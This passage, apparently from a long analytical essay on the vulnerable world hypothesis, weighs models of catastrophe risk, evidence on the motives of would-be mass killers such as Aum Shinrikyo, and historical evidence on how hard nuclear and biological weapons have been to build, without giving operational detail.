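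The effect is tiny, however, when the probabilities are small. If one of the 3,000 biologists carried all of the danger, a chance of three in a thousand per year, the median survival time of 231 years would fall by only about four months. In the appendix to his 2021 paper, Sotos shows that unequal chances add up as long as none is above about 10 per cent, so an actor three times as dangerous as the rest counts as three actors.

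In one of his examples, the median drops from 251 years to 4.2 because just one of the 2,755 billionaires has a 15 per cent chance per year of ending civilization. Nearly all of that drop comes from the increase in total danger, not from its concentration in one person. If the same total were spread evenly over all 2,755, the median would be 4.5 years. Concentration matters mainly because if a few people are far more dangerous than the typical member of the group, a survey of typical members would miss most of the risk.

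Not knowing *P* has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 180,000 actors, and it is equally likely that each has a two-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilization or that none would ever do it. The average is one in a million. Putting that average into the formula gives civilization a one-in-66-million chance of lasting a century, but the true chance is just over one half, because there is an even chance that no actor would ever destroy it. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. The survival curve falls steeply as *P* rises from zero and then flattens out, so the average chance of survival across the possible values of *P* is higher than the chance of survival at the average *P*.

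Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) discusses the same mistake in estimates of the number of alien civilizations. People usually make these estimates by multiplying single best guesses. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion civilizations if it came up heads, but none besides Earth if it came up tails. The average is five billion, yet an empty sky wouldn't be surprising, because the coin had a one in two chance of landing tails.

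Uncertainty of this kind also means that a civilization can learn from its own survival. In the example with 180,000 actors, ten years without a catastrophe would reduce the probability that they are dangerous from 50 per cent to less than 3 per cent. Survival may be weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to observe the other outcome. This problem is much smaller for a catastrophe that kills 15 per cent of humanity, because most people would live to see it.

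The same reasoning weakens a claim in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. The paper's model predicts that only about one civilization in 10^24 would be left after 80 times the median survival time, because the number halves with each median period. Sotos offers this as a candidate for what the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, whatever prevents nearly all planets from producing civilizations that spread through space. The prediction holds only if every civilization faces much the same odds for the whole period. If just one in a hundred had found a reliable defence or had no members willing to attack, about one in a hundred would survive indefinitely, 22 orders of magnitude more than the model predicts.

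### What halving the number of attackers would achieve

In Sotos's model, halving either *E* or *P* always doubles the median survival time. Bostrom expects much less benefit from reducing the number of people with destructive aims (the "apocalyptic residual"). He estimates that halving it would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, leaving aside indirect effects.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, and therefore how many attackers it would take. Suppose that somebody invents something with which an average person can kill at least a million people. Bostrom suggests that it is then about equally likely to enable one person to kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. At his threshold of about 1.2 billion deaths, this leads to very different requirements:

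| Deaths from each attack | Successful attacks needed | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 million | 120 | 1 in 67 million |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 670 million |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 4 billion |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 in 8 billion |

Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the old size and the new one. Bostrom's assumption is log-uniform, meaning that it gives each tenfold range the same probability. Halving a number moves it about 0.3 of a tenfold step. If the number needed could lie anywhere within three tenfold steps, halving the residual therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of preventing devastation, and if it could lie anywhere within six, about 5 per cent. Bostrom gives no calculation, but this one reproduces his two figures. The range from a million deaths to everyone alive covers just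 under four steps, which gives about 8 per cent.

Bostrom's other guess, that one person in a million would act, implies an even smaller benefit. If everyone had the means, there would be 8,000 attackers, and halving that number would still leave 4,000, more than enough in every row of the table. Getting below 1,200 would take a cut of more than 85 per cent, and even that would help only with the least destructive technology. The estimate of 5 or 10 per cent makes sense only if the number of successful attackers might well be much smaller, because the residual is smaller than he thinks, few of its members have the means, or most of their attacks fail.

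The log-uniform assumption expresses ignorance, and Bostrom says only that one should "arguably" adopt it. Anyone who thinks a weapon able to kill a million people is much more likely than one able to kill everyone should give more weight to the first row, where reducing the number of attackers is most likely to work.

Sotos's doubling and Bostrom's 5 or 10 per cent are compatible, because doubling a very short survival time adds little time. With eight billion actors at one in a billion, halving *P* extends the median survival time from one month to two. With 3,000 actors at one in a million, halving *P* extends the median from 231 years to 462 and cuts the risk over the next century from 26 per cent to 14.

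So reducing the number of would-be attackers works best while few people have the means. Suppose only 10,000 laboratory biologists could carry out an attack that takes only one person, and one person in a million would do it. The chance that the group includes such a person is about 1 per cent, and screening that kept out half of all would-be attackers would reduce it to about half a per cent. Bostrom therefore thinks closer screening of applicants to such laboratories could make a real difference in the first few years after a discovery.

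## How many people would do it: evidence on motives

The calculations so far rest on assumptions about how likely a person with the means to destroy civilization is to use them. Sotos assumes a yearly chance, and Bostrom guesses the size of the apocalyptic residual. Hardly anyone has ever had such means, so researchers cannot directly measure how often people use them. The indirect evidence comes from people who wanted to cause mass death and from people, such as airline pilots, whose work routinely gives them the means to kill a hundred strangers.

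### Who would press the button

Bostrom lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as motives, and people who act on them want different things. Someone full of hatred usually wants a particular group dead and his own side alive. An extortionist wants money and would rather not carry out the threat.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a world full of doomsday buttons and asks who would press one on purpose. Anyone who wanted human extinction would have to be both suicidal and omnicidal, wanting everyone else to die too. Most violent groups are neither. Human extinction would not have helped the Irish Republican Army win Northern Ireland, for example (Torres 2016, *Who would destroy the world?*). Most states also want to survive.

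Torres finds more likely candidates among people with other outlooks. Some radical environmentalists think the rest of nature would be better off without humans. Apocalyptic believers think the world must end before a better one can begin. Negative utilitarians think morality should aim to minimize suffering. The strictest form of this view seems to imply that killing everyone would be right, as the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958. Torres also includes superintelligent machines and "idiosyncratic" killers who act on a private grievance.

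Torres's examples of idiosyncratic killers include Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button, but this is a guess. They seem to have wanted revenge on bullies and a spectacular attack, which would need survivors to see it. Marvin Heemeyer, another of Torres's examples, spent more than two hours in 2004 wrecking buildings in his Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer, but killed only himself. People enraged at a community do not always want to kill its members, let alone everyone on Earth.

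Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates motives from aims and lists four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Motives and aims combine roughly as follows.

| Kind of person | What they want | Do they want everyone dead? | Do they want mass killing or collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
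| Strict negative utilitarian | An end to all suffering | Yes | Probably not, because survivors would suffer |
| Radical environmentalist | A world without people, or without industry | Some do | Some do |
| Apocalyptic believer | A purified world | Rarely, since many expect the faithful to survive | Some do |
| Killer with a private grievance | Revenge or notoriety | Possibly | Often, on a local scale |
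| Political terrorist | Territory or power | No | Sometimes, against an enemy |
| Extortionist | Money | No | Only as a threat |

Few of these people would be drawn to an act that kills everyone, but many more would be drawn to a weapon that destroys one city, including some who would be horrified at the thought of killing everyone. Enough people with such limited aims could together devastate civilization, even if none of them wanted to.

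Motives also affect the choice of weapon. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that the radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small group of its own. So RISE had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable. Theodore Kaczynski wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out.

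Bluffers make the residual look larger than it is, because police and researchers may count them as would-be attackers. People who don't believe the act will work make it look smaller than it is. Someone who thinks the button is a hoax might press it out of curiosity, and people looking for hatred or despair would not find him beforehand. In the easy-nukes world, the first destroyed city would end most such experiments, but it would also make bluffs more believable and therefore more profitable.

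### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted a worldwide catastrophe and had the money to attempt one. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the sect's weapons programmes by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the study in its early stages, summarizes its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

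Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, who called himself Shoko Asahara, predicted in 1985 that an apocalypse was coming and that he and his followers could avert it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should bring it about. The sect had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

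The violence grew gradually. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned to avoid attention from the authorities. The next year, members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, with help from ordinary members who probably often didn't know what they were helping with. Each crime seems to have lowered the inner circle's inhibitions about the next and made it harder for them to leave.

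In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars campaigning for seats in the Japanese parliament and won only a token number of votes. This defeat appears to have prompted the decision to start the apocalypse. The leaders pursued ideas from science fiction, including giant mirrors in space and a machine for causing earthquakes. They bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium, and they also spent millions of dollars on chemical and biological weapons.

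The biological programme failed. In 1990 and 1993, members released what they believed to be deadly material in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member fell into a tank of the material and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. Neighbours complained about the smell from one building and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

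The chemical programme had more success. On 20 March 1995, members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Torres gives figures of twelve dead and up to 5,000 sick. Bostrom's threshold is about ninety million times Zanders's death toll.

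Aum shows that a group can want a catastrophe and keep trying to cause one for years despite repeated failures. But its members expected to survive the war they hoped to start, so they would have had no use for a way to kill everyone. Torres has found no notable group that wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. When 39 members of the American sect Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997, they did not attack anyone else.

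Aum's failures also show that money and formal education can achieve little without practical skill. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. Bleek thinks they lacked the tacit knowledge the work required and would have met further obstacles even if they had overcome the ones that stopped them. But he blames their bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept.

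The failures with biological weapons are therefore good evidence that these weapons were hard to make in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about what a competent group could have done. They are no reason to feel safer about an act that needs no skill. If Aum's leaders could have made bombs from glass, metal and a battery in 1990, they would already have had a dozen people willing to kill, thousands of helpers and offices in four countries.

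### A base rate from the cockpit

Airline pilots provide a rough base rate for mass killing by people who have the means, because they could deliberately crash a plane on any working day. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner flew it into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Official investigators traced three other passenger airliner crashes between 1990 and 2019 to a pilot's own actions: Royal Air Maroc in 1994, EgyptAir in 1999 and LAM Mozambique in 2013. Egypt rejects the American finding on the EgyptAir crash.

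Suppose the world's airlines employed an average of 200,000 pilots over those thirty years, a round figure that may be well off. That makes six million pilot-years, so the four deliberate crashes amount to one per 1.5 million pilot-years. Adding two suspected cases, SilkAir in 1997 and Malaysia Airlines in 2014, raises the rate to one per million. Because four events are so few, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one per 5.5 million pilot-years to one per 600,000, even if the number of pilots were exactly right.

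The result is close to Sotos's assumption of one in a million, but only by coincidence, since the two numbers measure different things. Airlines and doctors screen pilots, and a second pilot can sometimes intervene, so the rate might be higher among members of the general public with the same power. Other differences probably make the pilot rate too high as an estimate of how many people would destroy the world. A crash kills about a hundred people, not billions, and a pilot who causes one may mainly want to die, with the passengers' deaths incidental. Someone who wants only to end his own life doesn't need a method that also kills his family and everyone else.

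If everyone on Earth had a button that would kill everyone, and pressed it as often as pilots crash on purpose, it would be pressed more than 5,000 times a year. For the world to have an even chance of lasting a century, people would have to be roughly 700,000 times less willing to press the button than pilots are to crash. They may be, because killing everyone is so much worse than crashing an aircraft, but we can't estimate how much less willing they are from the pilot figures.

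### Imitation and surveys

Publicity can give people the idea of a massacre. Harris and Klebold wanted their attack at Columbine to be as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, though Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he had any. Knowing about such weapons did not give Breivik the means to make them, and it doesn't for most people who read about them, but in the easy-nukes world it would.

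Suppose each attack, whether original or imitative, inspires *r* more on average. If *r* is below 1, each original attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, including itself. Compared with no imitation, the total is about 43 per cent higher if *r* is 0.3 and ten times as high if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the average total has no limit until people or materials run out. Making the act easier would raise *r*, because more of the people who felt inspired could carry it out.

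Two or three famous cases show only that imitation happens, and give no estimate of *r*.

Asking people whether they would end humanity is unlikely to produce a useful number either. In an informal poll on an internet forum in August 2024, two of the first five voters said they would release a machine certain to destroy all life. The voters were anonymous, chose to take part and had nothing at stake, so a joke looked the same as a sincere answer. A larger poll would have the same problem. If 1 per cent of respondents said yes as a joke and one in a million meant it, there would be 10,000 joke answers for every sincere one.

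Even a careful survey in which nobody answered as a joke would need an enormous sample. If nobody in a random sample of 3,000 said yes, the true share could still be as high as one in a thousand, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a share above one in a million would take about three million people, all answering no and all telling the truth, and people who seriously wanted to kill everyone would have good reason to lie.

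Lists of people who have openly called for human extinction also leave out anyone who has kept such urges quiet. The philosopher Simon Knutsson made this objection to Torres's list.

Surveys of apocalyptic belief give much larger numbers, but they measure how many people expect the end of the world, not how many would try to cause it. In a 2010 Pew Research Center poll cited by Torres, 41 per cent of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Very few of them try to hasten the end. Kallenborn and Ackerman see a danger only in believers who think they must cause the destruction themselves, since the others are generally content to prepare and wait.

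### Why mass destroyers are rare, and whether that is enough

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they consider it extremely unlikely that terrorists will do so, or cause a global collapse, in the near to medium term. So far, attackers' abilities have fallen vastly short of such ambitions. Most terrorists want political changes that they or their supporters can live to enjoy, and a world-ending attack would be much harder for one person than for a group.

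The need for a group is a real protection because willing people are hard to find. If one person in a million were willing, and these people were scattered at random, a willing person with 150 acquaintances would have about a 1 in 6,700 chance of knowing another. Kallenborn and Ackerman therefore think such groups usually need a shared ideology, and few ideologies recommend universal death. For example, they have found no group that has explicitly adopted strict negative utilitarianism.

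Aum weakens this argument somewhat. Asahara gathered people who were looking for a purpose and drew them into violence step by step, so he did not have to find a dozen people who already wanted an apocalypse. Not everyone who helped had to share his aim, or even know about it, so a group can have many more helpers than members who are willing to kill.

The sceptical case also depends on malice and skill rarely occurring in the same person. Bostrom guesses that 8,000 people are willing to cause mass destruction. If 99 in 100 of them would stop short of killing everyone, and nine in ten of the rest would lose their nerve, eight people remain. All eight could perform the act if anyone could. But if it requires a skill that only one person in 10,000 has, and the skill is no more common among those eight than among other people, the chance that any of them has it is less than one in a thousand.

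Even if sceptics are right that would-be mass destroyers are very rare, that rarity would not protect a world in which the act was easy. The sceptics' strongest argument is that the act is difficult, which keeps nearly all of these people harmless. Skill and malice are not completely independent, however. Torres cites research finding that the largest group of members in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement, consists of well-educated and technologically literate men. But even if the skill were ten times as common among the eight, the chance that any of them had it would be below one in a hundred.

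People whose wish to destroy does not last could also use an easy method. Aum's leaders kept up their purpose for about five years. Someone in a brief rage or delusion could not do that, but could carry out an act as quick as pressing a button.

### People whom threats cannot reach

Deterrence works by making people expect a punishment that outweighs what they would gain from an act. A prison sentence can deter an extortionist, who wants to spend the money. It does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and nobody would be left to impose it after an act that killed everyone.

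Some people who accept their own death can still be deterred if they care about something that will outlive them. Torres points out that suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots die for the sake of their group, so a threat to the group might stop them. Such a threat would not deter a person who wants everyone dead, because that person has no group to protect. Fear of losing the means to act can also have some effect. When police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud in 1990, the sect expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, but it resumed the programme in 1992. The remaining options for people who want everyone dead are to keep the means from them, to stop them in time, or to have fewer of them.

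Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues for the last of these in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He complains that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to the apocalyptic residual and why. He compares the group to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and thinks researchers should study which experiences bring people into it. He proposes that totalitarianism is an important cause, through what such regimes do to people and the ideas they spread.

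He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade. The novel makes this process believable, but the best-known real cases fit the theory poorly. Aum arose in democratic Japan, and Kaczynski and the Columbine killers grew up in the United States.

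Other causes may matter more. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to produce more ecological and apocalyptic terrorism, partly because apocalyptic movements tend to arise when societies are under severe stress. Reducing real injustice and hardship would not affect some attackers. *Irrational Rationales*, an article on how ideological killers justify killing, finds that some of their grievances come from their own lives, some come from the suffering of distant people, and some are entirely invented.

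Ćirković proposes deradicalizing people before they act, but admits this would at best delay a catastrophe. It would help most where an attack needs several willing people. He also warns that heavier surveillance could become creeping totalitarianism and radicalize more people.

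## Whether such an act exists or could be found

Nobody has publicly shown that a low-cost catastrophic act exists. If no such act ever becomes known, the number of people willing to perform one hardly matters. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis with the Friendly World Hypothesis, that technology will almost certainly never make humanity's end nearly inevitable, even under weak government.

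Nielsen could have defined his hypothesis as the negation of Bostrom's, so that exactly one of the two had to be true. He considers that a minor benefit and prefers a rival that is interesting in its own right. The negation would also cover worlds that nobody would call friendly. If "extremely likely" in Bostrom's hypothesis means a chance of at least 95 per cent, for example, the negation would be true of a world in which the chance peaked at 60 per cent.

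The two hypotheses can both be true, because Bostrom's is about devastation and Nielsen's is about the end of civilization. Both would hold if some future technology were almost certain to kill two billion people but could not kill the rest.

Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable at all. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors, at much lower cost.

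Nielsen writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that people will probably find simple recipes for catastrophe one day if discovery continues under present institutions. He offers this as an opinion, without a detailed argument. He thinks people's intuitions about this come from their training, since physicists and chemists have often seen simple rules produce startling effects and economists have not. That may explain why the two groups disagree, but it doesn't show which is right.

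### A planet covered in fuel

To show that an easy method of destruction could go unsuspected for a long time, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains. Each grain has a very thin coat of magnesium oxide, left over from a time when the air still held a little oxygen. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and take its oxygen:

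2Mg + CO₂ → 2MgO + C

Someone who could make a little oxygen and an intense spark could light a few grains through their coating. Those grains would draw more oxygen out of the surrounding carbon dioxide, and their heat would ignite the grains next to them. If the sands were widespread enough, the fire would burn everything in its path.

These people are safe only because they don't know that the ground can burn. The idea would seem absurd to them until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and by then starting the fire would be trivial. Since the fuel is the ground itself, no government could lock it up.

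Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, and a detailed calculation might show that the fire would lose too much heat to spread. Lightning or a meteorite might also have lit the sands long before anyone studied chemistry, unless natural sparks were too weak or too rare. So the example shows at most that such a world is possible, not how common such worlds are.

### The argument from survival

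The point about lightning applies more widely. If the world were easy to destroy, the argument goes, it would already have been destroyed, and nobody would be here to discuss it. People have used this reasoning against the possibility of ice-nine, the imaginary substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. If water could easily take such a form, some would have done so by chance in the past few billion years, and the oceans would be solid.

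This argument is good when the same conditions have already occurred many times in nature. Physicists used it to rule out disasters at particle colliders, because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for billions of years. It is much weaker when the dangerous arrangement is one of a vast number of possible arrangements, as Nielsen points out about water molecules.

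Suppose a catastrophe happens only if 200 on/off switches are all in the right position. There are about 1.6 × 10^60 combinations. A process that had tried a trillion random combinations every second since the Earth formed would have covered about one in 10^31 of them. But a person who understood the mechanism well enough to test the switches one at a time would need at most 200 trials. Similarly, physicists built an atomic bomb within seven years of discovering nuclear fission, though natural processes such as weather and geology had not produced one in four and a half billion years.

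Survival is also a biased sample, because only survivors can look back on it. Suppose a coin toss decided whether humanity got a dangerous world, with a 1 per cent chance of lasting until now, or a safe one, where survival was certain. Given that humanity has survived, an ordinary application of Bayes's rule puts the chance that this is the dangerous world at about 1 per cent. One objection is that anyone asking the question must be alive however the coin landed, so survival is not evidence either way and the odds are still even. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right.

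The dispute hardly affects catastrophes that most people would survive. The absence of any such attack in the historical record is therefore evidence that no act capable of causing one has long been cheap and well known, though it is hardly any evidence about acts that nobody has thought of yet.

### Knowledge and material in the nuclear case

Nuclear weapons are a partial test of whether secrecy or scarcity does more to stop individuals and private groups from causing mass destruction, because much of the knowledge needed to build them became public while the fissile material stayed scarce.

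In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the laboratory gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965. They could use anything in the open literature and had help with computing. A committee oversaw them but communicated only in writing, so that its members' reactions could not give hints. The physicists completed their design after about three person-years of work. Their great advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists was knowing from the start that a bomb was possible.

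Whether their bomb would have worked is less clear than most accounts suggest. Dobson recalled James Frank, a senior weapons designer, telling him that it would have made a bang "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicists also inferred their success from the reactions at their briefings, where civilian officials were stunned and scientists were unsurprised. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, finds no evidence in the official report that anyone but the designers expected the bomb to perform as planned. Censors removed most of the laboratory's own critique, but in the sentences that survive, the laboratory disputes the physicists' figures and calls their confidence unwarranted. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the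 top quarter of American physics PhDs.

Even a perfect design would have cost less than producing the fissile material. An appendix to the report estimated that the reactor and plants needed to produce it would cost about $60 million, or roughly $600 million today. Running them would take several hundred people and cost another $10 million a year. Wellerstein also stresses that turning a paper design into a working device would take much more work.

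Ted Taylor warned about terrorists, who could manage with much less than a state would need. The Livermore physicists had to aim for an explosion large enough to matter militarily, but Taylor and Mason Willrich argued in *Nuclear Theft* (1974) that even a bomb of less than a kilotonne could cause enough death and disorder if set off in the right place. A group content with a crude, unpredictable bomb could therefore skip much of the work that made the Livermore project hard.

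No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb in the half-century since. Nielsen attributes this to the control of fissile material. The record fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because few groups have seriously tried and some of those, like Aum, were inept. Selden later thought a terrorist group with great technical skill and a lot of resources could build a bomb.

Material is the main barrier to building nuclear weapons, but knowledge matters too. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), two sociologists argue from designers' recollections that practical skill is crucial. They think that if all design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Frank similarly thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that real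 understanding was much harder to pass on.

A would-be nuclear terrorist needs both scarce material and scarce skill. An act that used only common materials would leave only the scarcity of skill as an obstacle.

### How far skill protects

Biological weapons are the best real example of that situation. Most of the equipment has peaceful uses, so governments cannot restrict it as tightly as fissile material, but most weapons programmes have still failed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of this failure to how the programmes organized and managed their work. She found the same obstacles in the huge American and Soviet programmes and in the small ones run by South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made these obstacles worse, because people who must hide their work cannot freely learn from one another.

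A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan shows how little written instructions can achieve. As Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the plant received detailed protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed a weapon, but its staff could not produce it without scientists from the institute working beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years, for a total of five, and the finished weapon differed from the original. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a production site in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make such a weapon.

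Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals who don't realize they have it. An experienced biologist may say that cells look "happy" but be unable to explain what she sees. Other knowledge is divided among the members of a team and tends to be lost when the team splits up. Expertise also transfers badly from one organism to another, so a group that fails with one organism and switches to another has to start again.

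In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could do such work. He said at first that it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage, and at each one he thought of something else they would need to know. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. Experts may therefore underestimate how difficult their own work is, which is a reason for caution about their more alarming predictions.

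But the Soviet and American programmes wanted weapons that an army could store, transport and rely on. Someone who wants only a catastrophe can accept a far less dependable weapon, just as Taylor's terrorists could accept a crude bomb. If the weapon copies itself, as Joy feared, the attacker might also not need to produce it on a military scale. The history shows that military biological weapons were very hard to make in the twentieth century, but it is weaker evidence about what a less demanding attacker could do, particularly with later technology.

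The main reply to the argument from skill is that engineers are trying to make skill unnecessary. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes an article that describes synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, as including "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Other technologies have come to require less skill. Photographers, for example, once had to understand chemicals and darkrooms, but now they press a button. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert quotes Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny, who believe that the remaining barriers "are falling apart".

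Ouagrham-Gormley, a sceptic, observes that since the 1980s people have claimed that one innovation after another, most recently AI, would let untrained people make biological weapons. A beginner cannot tell when instructions are wrong, and a tool that makes one stage easier may not help with the others. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* identifies five "myths" in the common account that biology is becoming easy for everyone. Kathleen Vogel, in *AI and bio-threat assessments*, complains that assessments of biological threats now focus on the AI technology itself.

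Forty years of premature warnings are a good reason to distrust the next date anyone proposes, but they don't show that skill will always be necessary. The forecasts may have been wrong only about the timing. Customers who lack the skill for a difficult step may also be able to hire a company to do it, in which case the obstacle is whether the company will agree to do the work.

### Whether destruction is getting easier

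If technology were steadily giving individuals more destructive power, the trend might already be visible. Robin Hanson, in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), notes that many people say small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes and computers, but he had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of them. He quotes two others who had looked for the trend. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, plotted an index of how many people each weapon could theoretically kill. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons could kill only about as many people per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

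Kelly's claim is hard to verify, since no one knows the largest number of people that a lone arsonist killed in antiquity. But a flat trend would be evidence against a gradual danger, in which the skill needed to destroy the world falls a little every year. If that were happening, lone attackers should be killing more people each decade, well before any of them could kill everyone. A flat trend would be much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, since no one could have predicted the death toll at Hiroshima from those of the deadliest single bombs up to 1944.

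Hanson also worries about reasoning from extreme cases. People can always describe an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent, but they can also describe one that it would cause, and it may be very hard to weigh the two. This is an objection to drastic remedies and doesn't address whether the danger is real.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the centuries. Nielsen treats this trend as a serious challenge to his own fears, because people became safer even as individuals became more powerful. Perhaps better institutions and a greater willingness to cooperate have more than made up for the added power. Pinker added in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that turning more powerful technologies into weapons generally takes more people, which gives others more chances to intervene.

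However, average levels of violence are a poor guide to rare events. If Bostrom's guess of 8,000 people willing to cause mass destruction were right, a hundredfold fall would still leave 80, and one would be enough. Pinker's point about large teams is more relevant and fits nuclear weapons well. But it generalizes from past technologies, and a low-cost catastrophic act would by definition be an exception.

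The physicist David Deutsch gives a more fundamental reason for optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow, provided they acquire the right knowledge, and that nobody can foresee what people will learn in the future. Predictions of ruin therefore tend to include new dangers but leave out new defences.

That is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but the existence of a defence doesn't guarantee that people will find it in time. Nielsen also raises the possibility of "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what other technologies people had. His example, which he finds implausible, is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He takes destructive self-replicating machines more seriously. If a dominant recipe exists, the only useful knowledge might be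 how to stop people from reaching it.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, objects to the evidence for extreme biological risk. He is responding to Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 this century in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord argues that as biological technology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone bent on worldwide catastrophe grows thousands or millions of times larger. This argument assumes that a way to cause such a catastrophe exists, which Thorstad doubts.

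He has also complained that people who work on these risks refused to describe them to him because the details could be dangerous. They also turned down his suggestion that they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA. His claim that most experts think the risk is low is weakly supported, since a critic pointed out that he had cited only three groups of experts. Doubts about human extinction apply only partly to Bostrom's lower threshold of 15 per cent.

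A civilization might also collapse without anyone discovering a technology that could destroy it, or wanting it destroyed. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that technological progress may make societies so complex and interdependent that one failure sets off others until the whole system breaks down. Electricity, food, water and payments all depend on one another, for instance, and companies that cut costs by removing spare capacity leave less to fall back on when one of these systems fails.

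Fragility also matters for deliberate attacks. An attack that kills 100,000 people directly would be far below Bostrom's threshold in a society that could contain the damage, but it might pass it in one where the damage spread. A low-cost catastrophic act could therefore become possible without any new invention, if an old kind of attack became more destructive.

### What would change a reasonable person's mind

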